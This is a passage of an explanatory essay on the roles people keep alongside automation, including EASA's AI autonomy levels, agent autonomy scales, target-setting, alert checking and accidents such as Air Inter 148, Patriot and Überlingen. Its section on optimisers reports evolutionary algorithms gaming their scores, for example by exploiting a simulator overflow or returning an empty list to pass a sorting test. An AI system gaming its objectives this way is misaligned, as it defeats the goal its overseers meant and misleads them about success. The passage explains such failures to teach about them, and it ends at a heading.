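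Shneiderman also rejects Johnson and colleagues' hope for software that behaves like a teammate, insisting that computers are not teammates and should support human activity. The disagreement matters less for particular features, because both sides want the person to be able to see what the machine is doing and direct it.

### The scales in use now

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses levels in its plans for regulating AI. In a March 2024 concept paper, EASA adopts the four stages of the 2000 model and adds authority, which it defines as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. It sets out three levels, each in two parts.

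| Level | What the AI system does | User's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps gather or analyse information | Full | Predicting how fast an aircraft will climb |
| 1B | Helps the user choose between options | Full | Suggesting a radio frequency |
| 2A | Acts automatically, while the user can check every decision and step in at any point | Full | Configuring the aircraft for its approach |
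| 2B | Makes some decisions itself, while the user monitors and can step in | Partial | A virtual co-pilot that shares tasks with the pilot |
| 3A | Decides and acts, while the user steps in after an alert | Limited | A fleet of drones under one remote operator |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | None | – |

The scale applies only to systems that contain machine learning, so it does not cover conventional autopilots. A system takes the highest level that any of its functions reaches, and an applicant who is in doubt must assume the higher level. The level stays fixed even if the pilot switches some functions off during a flight. EASA avoids the difficulty the airlines had with their ladders because it uses the level to decide how much evidence a manufacturer must produce, not to tell pilots how to fly or to predict how well they will fly.

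EASA also had to choose the size of the task to classify. Johnson and colleagues observe that almost any machine is fully autonomous if its task is small enough. EASA's concept paper therefore asks applicants to classify the high-level task that the user shares with the system, and not to divide it into small functions that no one would have supervised anyway. The FAA's categories, by contrast, apply to separate tasks.

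In the 2014 meta-analysis, harm was most likely to begin when automation went from helping to analyse information to helping to select an action, which is the border between EASA's levels 1A and 1B. EASA considers the user to have full authority at both levels. If the laboratory finding carries over to cockpits, a pilot could keep full authority over a decision and still become worse at making it unaided.

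The level of automation does not determine how dangerous an error would be, and EASA assesses that danger separately. In 2024 it planned at first to keep machine-learned components out of the two most critical categories of aircraft equipment, whatever their level of automation.

On 10 November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, which respond to the EU's AI Act and, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, cover levels 1 and 2. EASA expects the rules to maintain current safety while making AI easier to introduce. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, wants AI systems to be open to scrutiny and, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, rejects "black box" systems whose workings nobody can understand or track. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that comments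 had closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond. A second proposal is to adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

EASA later extended its guidance to level 3, advanced automation, in a draft of its next concept paper, released on 3 June 2026 and open for comment until 12 August. At this level, the user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). The draft also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. By September the scale had a fourth level, level 0, at the bottom. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes level 0 as AI that gathers and analyses information without dealing directly with a user or feeding into a decision. EASA also warns there that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and asks authorities to check whether the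 person's role is realistic in abnormal conditions.

Researchers have begun to build similar scales for AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: an operator who directs the agent throughout, a collaborator who plans and works alongside it, a consultant who gives advice when the agent asks, an approver who deals only with cases that need permission, and an observer who watches and can switch the agent off. The paper treats the level as a design decision separate from the agent's ability, so a developer could keep a very capable agent at a low level.

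On the 1978 scale, an approver would be at two levels. The agent waits for consent before a risky action, such as sending a payment, as at level 5. For everything else it acts without waiting for consent, as at level 7 or above, so the user's safety depends on how well somebody has decided which actions are risky.

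## Turning goals into targets a machine can follow

Scales of automation describe who chooses and carries out an action after someone has set the goal. Setting that goal is the first of the five roles that people keep. Much of this work is turning a goal, such as a safe landing, into numbers that a controller can use.

A control loop drives the error, e = r − y, towards zero whether or not the set point r was a sensible choice. Suppose a pilot sets an altitude of 5,000 feet on a course towards a 6,000-foot mountain. An autopilot that holds altitude perfectly will have an error of zero until the aircraft hits the slope. Better sensors or a faster controller would not help, because they only bring the aircraft closer to the altitude the pilot set.

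### Ill-structured and wicked problems

In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, called a problem well structured, and so suitable for a machine, if it meets several conditions. There must be a definite test for any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. The solver must be able to represent the starting point, the goal and the possible moves between them, and the amount of computation required must be practical. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill structured. Holding an altitude is well structured, but designing a house is ill structured because a client who asks for a comfortable home has given the architect no test for comfort and no list of possible layouts.

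Simon did not think this boundary kept such work for humans. The architect in his example breaks the design of a house into smaller problems, such as choosing the heating, and adds constraints from memory or from the client until each part is well structured enough to solve. Simon saw no reason a program with enough knowledge couldn't do the same.

In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, published the same year, the planners Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber described a harder kind of problem, which they called "wicked", meaning tricky rather than morally bad. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation and no clear end point, and its solutions are better or worse rather than true or false. Every attempt to solve one also has lasting consequences, because a city can't build a motorway as an experiment and then remove all trace of it. More knowledge may not resolve such a problem. Two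 residents may agree on every traffic count while one thinks the city has too few roads and the other thinks it has too many cars, and each description favours a different solution.

### A bridge in numbers

An engineering project can contain both wicked and ill-structured problems. Deciding whether a city needs another footbridge, and where, may be a wicked problem. Once the city has decided, it might ask an engineer for "a safe, comfortable bridge", which is merely an ill-structured problem. The Eurocodes, Europe's common standards for structural design, supply many of the missing tests.

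| What the city wants | What the engineer works with | What somebody had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| It holds a crowd | A load of 5 kilonewtons per square metre, or about seven adults, multiplied by a safety factor of 1.35 | How dense a crowd to plan for, and how much margin is worth paying for |
| It feels steady | Acceleration of at most 0.7 m/s² vertically and 0.2 m/s² sideways in normal use | How much movement walkers will put up with |
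| Its parts fit | A tolerance in millimetres for each part | How much misalignment the structure can take |

Committees made some of these judgments years before the project began, so the engineer may barely notice them. But the engineer still has to decide whether the standard case fits this bridge, which might carry a marathon once a year.

London's Millennium Footbridge opened in June 2000 and closed two days later because it swayed from side to side under the crowds. Pat Dallard and colleagues, who worked on the bridge, explained the cause in *The London Millennium Footbridge* (2001). When a deck moves sideways, people adjust their steps to keep their balance, which pushes the deck further. The British code at the time included a test for vertical vibration caused by walkers but none for this effect. The bridge was strong enough and met the written comfort limit, but people holding on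 to the handrail could tell that it was uncomfortable. The engineers added dozens of dampers, and the bridge reopened in 2002.

### Optimisers that meet the letter of a target

Design software often searches thousands of candidates for the one with the best score. Suppose an engineer asks it for the lightest square steel bar, three metres long and hinged at both ends, that can carry 100 kilonewtons of compression without the stress exceeding 250 newtons per square millimetre. The answer is a bar 20 millimetres wide. That bar would bow sideways and collapse under about 3 kilonewtons, or 3% of the load. The software chose it because the engineer specified a limit on stress but forgot to include buckling.

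In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues collected many similar results from evolutionary algorithms, which generate designs, keep the best and vary them. In one case, Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft that catch a cable on landing, and the score rewarded low forces on the aircraft. Some programs earned perfect scores by braking hard enough to kill a real pilot, because the number for the force overflowed in the simulator and registered as zero. In another case, a program for repairing faulty software had to fix a sorting routine. The test checked only that the output contained nothing out of order, so the "repaired" routine passed by always returning an empty list.

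Better simulators would prevent only some of these failures. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used evolution to arrange real transistors into an oscillator, a circuit that generates a repeating signal. One successful circuit was actually a radio that picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers.

These are anecdotes that researchers remembered because they were striking, so they don't show how often optimisers go wrong. Engineers can usually fix the score once they have seen the trick, and the same methods can produce excellent designs. For example, NASA flew an evolved antenna on its three Space Technology 5 satellites in 2006. The planned orbit had changed during development, and the first evolved antenna no longer suited the mission. The software had no way of detecting this, so the engineers rewrote the requirements and used it to evolve a new antenna.

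### Two blood glucose targets

A target can be wrong even when it is easy to measure and many experts support it. High blood glucose is common in intensive care and is associated with a higher risk of death. An early single-centre trial in surgical patients suggested that lowering glucose with insulin saved lives, and many professional organisations later recommended tight control.

*Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients* (Finfer, Chittock and colleagues, 2009) reports the NICE-SUGAR trial, which tested that advice. The researchers randomly assigned 6,104 adults in 42 hospitals to one of two glucose targets. In both groups, staff gave insulin through a drip, following a computerised algorithm on a website. In the conventional group, they started insulin when glucose rose above 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and reduced and then stopped it when glucose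 fell below 144 mg/dL.

| | Tight control | Conventional control |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 81–108 mg/dL | 180 mg/dL or less |
| Average glucose achieved | 115 mg/dL | 144 mg/dL |
| Patients with severely low glucose (40 mg/dL or less) | 206 of 3,016 (6.8%) | 15 of 3,014 (0.5%) |
| Deaths within 90 days | 829 of 3,010 (27.5%) | 751 of 3,012 (24.9%) |

There was about one extra death for every 38 patients under tight control. The odds of death were 1.14 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.28), so the true increase could be slight or about twice the estimate. Anyone who looked only at the glucose readings would have judged the tight algorithm a fair success, because it brought the average close to the target.

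Finfer and colleagues could not tell whether the harm came from the lower glucose itself, the extra insulin, the episodes of very low glucose or something else. Staff also knew which target each patient had. However, the review article *Intensive Care Unit Acquired Weakness as a Modifiable Organ Dysfunction* reports that the more recent TGC-fast trial found no difference in survival between tight and loose control in patients who did not receive early feeding through a vein. Guidelines now recommend a target of 140–180 mg/dL. A much higher target may be no better. *Accuracy of continuous glucose monitoring in critically ill patients* cites a trial in patients with type 2 diabetes, in which 29.5% died with a target of roughly 180–250 mg/dL and 24.9% with a standard target of about 110–180 mg/dL.

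The trial is therefore strong evidence against one glucose target for one group of patients, but weak evidence that tighter control is worse in general. Discovering the mistake required counting deaths among thousands of patients, and a glucose controller does not receive that data.

### What the user of an insulin system still sets

Many people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make little or no insulin, rely on a controller all day. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, an algorithm calculates the insulin dose and a pump delivers it. Most current systems are hybrid closed loops, in which the machine adjusts the background insulin and the user gives an extra dose for each meal.

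CamAPS FX, a phone app that runs one such system, needs only the user's body weight and total daily insulin dose to start. According to Close Concerns' *mylife and CamDiab introduce CamAPS Liberty fully closed-loop feature*, the default glucose target is 104 mg/dL, which the user can change to anything from 80 to 198, and the app updates insulin delivery every 8 to 12 minutes. Users can also adjust their carbohydrate ratios, which convert the carbohydrate in a meal into a dose of insulin, according to a patient leaflet from Cambridge University Hospitals. They must also allow for exercise, because the system mostly reacts to changes that have already begun.

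Choosing a glucose target of 104 mg/dL sets the controller's goal, while announcing a meal gives it early information about a disturbance that the sensor will detect only later. Engineers are steadily removing the need for such announcements. The iLet, a pump system cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, needs only the user's body weight to start and lets the user describe a meal as small, medium or large. On 1 September 2026, mylife Diabetes Care and CamDiab launched CamAPS Liberty in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, a mode of the app that needs no routine meal doses.

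Skipping meal announcements may worsen glucose control, as PMLive reports for another system, DBLG2, which lets users skip them. But the evidence so far is fairly encouraging. In the CLOSE IT trial, described in *Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement*, Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues had adults use an open-source system with announcements for 12 weeks, then tested it without them. Hillis (2026), in *CamAPS Liberty®*, an article for a diabetes charity that funded the trial, reports that participants spent a similar share of time in the desired glucose range with or without announcements.

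Even with Liberty, somebody has to decide when the mode is appropriate. Nobody has studied it in pregnancy or in children under 13, and Hillis notes that it is not recommended for either group. The user turns it on, and according to The Diabetes Times' *CamAPS Liberty®*, they can still give a manual dose or use Boost and Ease-off, which temporarily make insulin delivery stronger or weaker. The choice of target also depends on facts a glucose sensor cannot detect. The app's default of 104 mg/dL falls inside the range that did harm in NICE-SUGAR, yet it may suit a healthy adult at home. A reading of 150 would be high for that person but within the guidelines for a patient in intensive care.

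### Air Inter flight 148

On the evening of 20 January 1992 an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter was approaching Strasbourg in darkness and cloud. The captain had told his co-pilot that the final descent would follow a path of 3.3 degrees. The aircraft instead descended at 3,300 feet per minute and hit a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board.

The rate needed for a given path depends on the aircraft's speed over the ground:

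descent rate = ground speed × tan(path angle)

At 140 knots, a typical approach speed, an aircraft covers about 14,200 feet every minute. The tangent of 3.3 degrees is 0.058, so following a 3.3-degree path means descending at about 820 feet per minute. Descending at 3,300 feet per minute at the same speed gives a path of about 13 degrees, four times as steep.

The FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, a study of the accident, explains that the pilots used one knob to set either the flight path angle, in degrees, or the vertical speed, in feet per minute. A button switched between the two modes, and both values appeared in the same small window. An angle of 3.3 degrees down appeared as "-3.3". A descent of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "-33", because the display left out the last two zeros. A nearby label showed which mode was active. If the captain turned the knob to thirty-three without noticing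 that it was in vertical speed mode, the autopilot would have followed his setting and descended at 3,300 feet per minute.

Nobody has proved that he did so. The French Commission of Investigation's *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993) considers a misunderstanding about the mode, or a mistake in entering the value, "quite probable", and a fault in the control panel very improbable. Neither pilot corrected the descent. A late change of plan had suddenly increased their workload, and both were concentrating on lining up with the runway. They also skipped many of the required calls and checks. The aircraft had no system to warn them that they were nearing the ground. French rules did not require one, and Air Inter had decided against it after trials produced many false alarms.

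The Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993) accepts that the crew checked poorly, but argues that such lapses could happen again whatever the level of training. It judges that the design of the controls made mix-ups more likely and that the main flight display gave pilots little chance of catching them. It recommends using an unambiguous format and showing the target value among the main flight instruments. Airbus later changed the window to show all four digits, so the same vertical speed appears as "-3300".

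### Can a machine compute its own targets?

Computers can often work out targets from higher goals, which seems to make the human role of setting targets unnecessary. In the A320's flight path angle mode, already available in 1992, the pilot selects a descent angle, such as 3.3 degrees, and the autopilot works out the descent rate. A database of approach procedures could supply the angle too, leaving the pilot to choose only the runway.

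Sheridan and Hennessy describe supervised systems as a hierarchy in which the reasons for a decision lie one level up and the means one level down. A patient takes a dose of insulin to reach a glucose level, aims for that level to prevent complications and death, and wants to prevent those in order to live a life they want. Automating one level moves the judgment up to the next, as when a flight management system supplies an autopilot's next altitude.

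Higher goals take longer to measure. A sensor can report glucose every few minutes, but NICE-SUGAR measured survival at 90 days, and a single result that late can't be used to adjust the patient's drip. The controller therefore needs a substitute that it can measure often, and somebody has to check from time to time that the substitute still serves the goal. Much of that checking is statistical, and a machine could do a good deal of it.

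For higher-level goals, data alone are not enough to set the targets. In October 2026 Brynn Marks and colleagues published standards for fully closed-loop insulin systems, summarised by Isaacs (2026) in *Diabetes Dialogue*. A system must work without requiring users to announce meals or exercise. It must also keep glucose between 70 and 140 mg/dL for more than 50%, 70% or 90% of the time, depending on its class, and below 54 mg/dL for less than 1%. The group preferred this narrow range to the usual wider one because emerging evidence links it more closely to damage to small blood vessels. That reason is factual, so new data could overturn it. But the standards also give equal weight to patients' own reports, including their distress and quality of life. No experiment can show that this weighting is correct, because it reflects how much the group thinks each thing matters.

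The chain of goals ends, then, at those that people value for their own sake and have the right to choose. The patient usually has that right for their own treatment, and a public body has it for a footbridge. A machine might predict their choices very well by asking them or studying their past choices. But the prediction would be right only if it matched what they wanted, so they would remain the source of the goal.

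This answer justifies keeping much less human work than defenders of the human role may hope. One committee's decision can govern a million pumps, and nobody has to be present while they run. The answer also gives no reason to make a pilot convert degrees into feet per minute or a patient count carbohydrates. Automating those steps removes chances for error, as long as people can still see and change the goal the steps serve.

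### What the role requires of a person

Entering a target takes little skill, but choosing a good one requires knowing what it is for. A doctor who treats a glucose target of 100 mg/dL as the goal itself, rather than as a means of keeping a patient alive, has no reason to look at survival and change the target. The person setting the target also has to know which units and mode the machine will use to interpret the number, and when a target chosen for one situation no longer fits. For example, a diabetic may need a higher glucose target before a run than before bed.

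Above all, the person needs to work out independently what should happen next. On a 3.3-degree path, flight 148 should have lost about 400 feet in its first half-minute of descent. At 3,300 feet per minute, it would lose 1,650 feet in that time. A pilot who expects to lose about 400 feet can catch the mistake without knowing which mode is active.

The same captain had caught a similar deviation less than seven weeks earlier. According to the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), his A320 was levelling off on 4 December 1991 when its descent rate unexpectedly grew to 5,000 feet per minute. He overrode the autopilot and levelled the aircraft himself. On the approach to Strasbourg, about 30 seconds into the descent, he remarked that they needed to watch it. The aircraft struck the mountain about 15 seconds later.

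## Checking whether an alert is true

The A320 that crashed near Strasbourg had no ground-proximity warning, partly because such warnings had often been false in the airline's trials. Any alarm for a rare danger is prone to false alerts, even if it detects the danger well. Somebody therefore has to judge whether a particular alert is true, which is the second role that people keep.

### Why most alarms for rare events are false

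Suppose a hospital's software screens 10,000 prescriptions, of which 1% are dangerous. It flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 alerts are true, so the positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are true) is about 8%. Safe prescriptions outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1, so flagging a small share of them produces far more alerts than flagging most of the dangerous ones. People often expect a value near 90%, because the software detects 90% of the dangerous prescriptions.

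In general,

positive predictive value = pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the base rate (the share of all cases that are dangerous), d is the share of dangerous cases that the software flags, and f is the share of safe cases that it flags. On a ward where 10% of prescriptions were dangerous, the same software would produce 900 true alerts and 900 false ones, so half its alerts would be true. For half its alerts to be true at a base rate of 1%, it would have to flag only 0.9% of safe prescriptions instead of 10%. A manufacturer therefore cannot say how likely an alert is to be true without knowing the base rate where the customer will use the software.

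Even an alert that is probably false raises the estimated chance of danger, in this example from 1% to 8%. The absence of an alert lowers it to about 0.1%.

### When to act on an alert

Whether to act on an alert depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes as well as the chance that it is true. Let q be that chance, M the harm from ignoring a true alert, and F the harm from acting on a false one. On average, ignoring an alert costs qM and acting on it costs (1 − q)F. Acting is better when

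M ÷ F > (1 − q) ÷ q

For the hospital's software, the right-hand side is 990 ÷ 90 = 11, so a doctor should act if a miss would do more than 11 times as much harm as a false alarm. If acting means ordering a $20 blood test, the test is worthwhile whenever a miss would cost more than $220. If acting means withholding the only drug that works, a false alarm is much more harmful, and an 8% chance that the alert is true may not justify it.

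The rule assumes that someone can measure both harms on the same scale. It also includes only two choices, although people can often look for more evidence before deciding.

### How doctors handle prescribing alerts

Much of the evidence on how people check alerts comes from hospitals and clinics. Their software compares a new prescription with the patient's record and warns of allergies, unsuitable doses or drugs that interact. Doctors can usually override the warning, often by choosing a reason from a list.

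*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews 23 studies of alert overrides. Doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts, depending on the study. Reviewers, mostly pharmacists and doctors, checked samples of the overrides against guidelines and patients' records, and judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate. Override rates do not seem to have fallen since. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a 326-bed hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts in 2020.

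Those ranges are too wide to support a general conclusion about doctors' judgment. One intensive-care study in the review found that 0% of drug-interaction overrides were appropriate, and another found that 82% were. Reviewers within a study generally agreed closely, so much of the gap probably comes from differences in the alerts hospitals displayed and the criteria researchers applied.

Two studies of the same 36 primary care practices, all affiliated with Harvard teaching hospitals, show how much the type of alert matters. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) examined warnings about drug interactions. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined warnings about drugs that may be unsafe for patients with weak kidneys. Both used alerts from 2009 to 2011.

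| | Drug interactions | Kidney function |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 24,849 | 4,120 |
| Share overridden | 60.2% | 78.2% |
| Overrides reviewed | 496 | 289 |
| Overrides judged appropriate | 338 (68.2%) | 85 (29.4%) |

Slight and colleagues sampled only the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so the figure of 68.2% does not describe all the practices' overrides. Cho and colleagues sampled both frequent and less frequent overriders and found similar shares of appropriate overrides in the two groups (28.4% and 31.6%). How often someone overrides these alerts may therefore be a poor indicator of how well they judge them.

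An alert can be true even when overriding it is appropriate. Often the two drugs did interact, and the doctor promised to manage the risk. The reviewers had accepted 121 overrides in which the prescriber chose "will monitor as recommended", but when Slight and colleagues searched the patients' records, they found the monitoring in only 43 cases. Across all the reasons prescribers gave, they followed through on 214 of the 338 appropriate overrides, so only 43% of all 496 overrides were both appropriate and properly followed up.

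Of the 158 inappropriate overrides, 45 exposed patients to a sharp fall in blood pressure and 34 to serotonin syndrome, a potentially fatal drug reaction. Only five of the 23 studies in the 2020 review looked at actual harm, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more harm.

### What a doctor can add

The kidney alerts depended on an estimate of how quickly the patient's kidneys were clearing waste from the blood. For metformin, a common diabetes drug, the limit was 50 millilitres per minute. Most of the appropriate overrides involved a value that was close to a limit or only temporarily below it. A doctor can see from six months of results that a patient's kidneys are stable, which a rule that uses only the latest result cannot detect.

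Reviewers judged 36% of overrides appropriate when the doctor or nurse was renewing a prescription, but only 5% when the drug was new to the patient. This is probably because a renewal comes with a history of how the patient has tolerated the drug. But prescribers cited tolerance too freely. They gave it as a reason in 180 of the reviewed cases, and the reviewers accepted 58 of them.

Doctors in the studies also overrode alerts because the patient had stopped taking one of the drugs, because the record contained an allergy the patient did not have, or because they had already told the patient not to take the two drugs together. In each case the doctor had a fact missing from the software's data. Programmers could supply some of these facts, since software can calculate a six-month trend as easily as read the latest value, but a conversation in the consulting room is harder to capture unless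 somebody records it.

### Showing fewer alerts

Frequent irrelevant alerts can lead people to dismiss important ones too, which is called alert fatigue. The obvious remedy is to show fewer alerts, and the Harvard practices had already reviewed their roughly 5,000 interaction rules and sorted them into three levels. The most serious alerts blocked the prescription until the doctor stopped one of the drugs. Those at the middle level, which Slight and colleagues studied, prompted the doctor to give a reason for overriding them. The least serious appeared without interrupting the doctor. The practices had also switched off kidney alerts for mild impairment.

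Nearly a third of the sampled interaction overrides were still inappropriate, so trimming alone did not solve the problem. But neither study compared the same doctors before and after, so trimming may have helped a great deal.

Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan required doctors to phone the pharmacist for a password that changed daily before they could override a warning about two drugs that should not be combined. In *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) found that doctors still overrode 111 of 170 alerts (65.3%). The patients' records showed no resulting harm, but with so few cases, the true rate of harm could be as high as about 3%.

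Those 170 alerts were what remained of 1,449 after removing repeats for the same doctor, patient and pair of drugs. Some repeats occurred because doctors re-entered an order while they worked out the password system. Nasuhara and colleagues suggest temporarily silencing an alert once a doctor has overridden it for that patient, which should remove many interruptions at little risk. Poly and colleagues suggest starting with alerts about allergies, duplicate drugs and drugs outside the hospital's approved list, because doctors usually have good reason to override them.

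Other filters remove some true alerts along with the false ones. Suppose a stricter version of the software in the first example flags 80% of dangerous prescriptions and 2% of safe ones. It produces 80 true alerts and 198 false ones, which raises the positive predictive value from 8% to 29%. That is 792 fewer false alarms, but the software now misses 20 dangerous prescriptions instead of 10. Assuming doctors act on every alert, the stricter version is better only if a miss does less than about 79 times as much harm as a false alarm. A hospital might reasonably use it for drugs that cause nausea but not for drugs that can stop the heart.

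### Petrov and the five missiles

Sometimes the content of an alert is evidence that it is false. On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet command centre near Moscow when a satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. His job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* describes the tension at the time. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and the country was on alert for retaliation. Petrov correctly reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the satellite's sensors.

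Petrov later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new system and had no confirmation from ground radar, although radar could not have seen missiles so soon after launch. His first reason fits the arithmetic of base rates:

odds of attack after the alert = odds before × (chance of seeing five missiles in an attack ÷ chance of seeing five in a malfunction)

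Suppose that one attack in 100 would begin with only five missiles, while half of all malfunctions would show about that many. Seeing five missiles would then make an attack 50 times less likely, relative to a malfunction, than it was before the count. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how Petrov could judge the alert using his knowledge of military strategy, which satellite sensors do not provide.

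The possible harms also favoured caution. Acting on a false warning could have started a nuclear war, while dismissing a true one would have taken away some of the few minutes Soviet leaders had to respond. When a false alarm is at least as harmful as a miss, the threshold rule justifies acting only if the alert is more likely true than false.

Petrov's success is weak evidence about human checkers, because an officer who dismissed every warning without thinking would also have been right that night and on every other night of the Cold War. People can also take a false warning seriously, at least for a time. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), an analysis of software in military accidents, the United States began to prepare for retaliation in 1979 after data from a training tape entered its missile warning computers.

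### The Patriot shootings

In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Patriot's computer classifies objects on radar and, in automatic mode, fires unless the operator stops it.

Patriot operated among far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days and only nine enemy ballistic missiles that Patriot had to engage, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, the army psychologist John Hawley (2007) reports that US units made 11 engagements, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The units shot at only about one friendly flight in 20,000, but those two mistakes made up 18% of their engagements.

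The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when the computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. None of the nine successful engagements was against this type of missile, so the base rate for that alert was even lower than the overall figures suggest. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) found that the computer's criteria, which the descending Tornado met, covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, although designers could have limited the criteria to the threat from Iraq.

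The crew checked the alert by sending a signal requesting the aircraft's identity. They received no reply, probably because the Tornado's identification equipment had lost power without warning its pilots. But the computer already used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria, so the check gave the crew little new evidence. A wider picture of air traffic or a second identification signal would have given them better evidence, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they had not loaded the codes for the second signal. They had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The Ministry of Defence concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

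Commanders then added a second check, which helped cause the next accident. They had batteries keep their launchers on standby so that the computer could not fire until somebody had looked again. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how radar interference created a false missile track. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no missile where the track had been, but the interceptor's seeker detected the F/A-18. The officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot, much as the crew of flight 148 may have lost track of theirs.

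Experts disagree about how much better operators could have done. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. *Machine Failing* argues that even experienced crews would have had too little time and information to overrule the computer, and blames a development process that left known faults in place. Hawley agrees that tests had revealed the misclassification problem and that operators' training did not cover it. He supports more human control, but only with much better training, because a poorly trained crew leaves "a de facto fully automated system."

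Removing the automatic mode would have carried its own risk. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco point out in *The Human Side of Automation* (2005) that Patriot successfully engaged ballistic missiles in that mode in both Gulf wars. After the second shooting, the US Air Force stopped batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley considers this impractical against ballistic missiles, which often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. No more ballistic missiles came, so the effect of the delay is unknown.

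The army later taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script. Other air defences have the same problem. In December 2024 a US Navy ship in the Red Sea shot down a US fighter after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Both crew members ejected safely.

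### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft were on converging paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates how soon they will be closest. At that height, it warns the crew of traffic about 48 seconds before the aircraft are closest. At about 35 seconds, the two aircraft's computers coordinate to tell one crew to climb and the other to descend.

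The table follows the timeline in the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a study of the accident.

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The air traffic controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports that it is descending on TCAS advice |
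| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the system's instruction to climb, but the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. Both aircraft descended and collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

The controller was working alone and moving between two screens to handle a late arrival. Maintenance had disabled his visual conflict alert and main telephone line. When the Boeing's crew reported its descent, he was busy at the other screen. The Tupolev crew's manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important protection and TCAS as an additional aid. In *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident investigators (BFU) listed incomplete and partly contradictory rules on TCAS among the causes.

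The controller's plan might have worked on its own. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have been about 1,100 feet below it at the time of the collision. TCAS would probably have worked too if both crews had obeyed it. The danger came from combining the two, because a pilot who overrides TCAS cannot know that the other pilot will do the same. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, an analysis on a website for pilots, explains that international rules now require pilots to follow TCAS over a controller.

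The threshold rule supports this policy. A needless climb of a few hundred feet usually does little harm, while a collision can kill everyone on both aircraft, so obeying makes sense even if many of the system's instructions are unnecessary. The design still gives pilots time to check the alert. After the first warning, they should look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre, because their display is too imprecise and the other crew would not know their plan. When the instruction comes, about 13 seconds later, they should follow it at once.

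### When a human check helps

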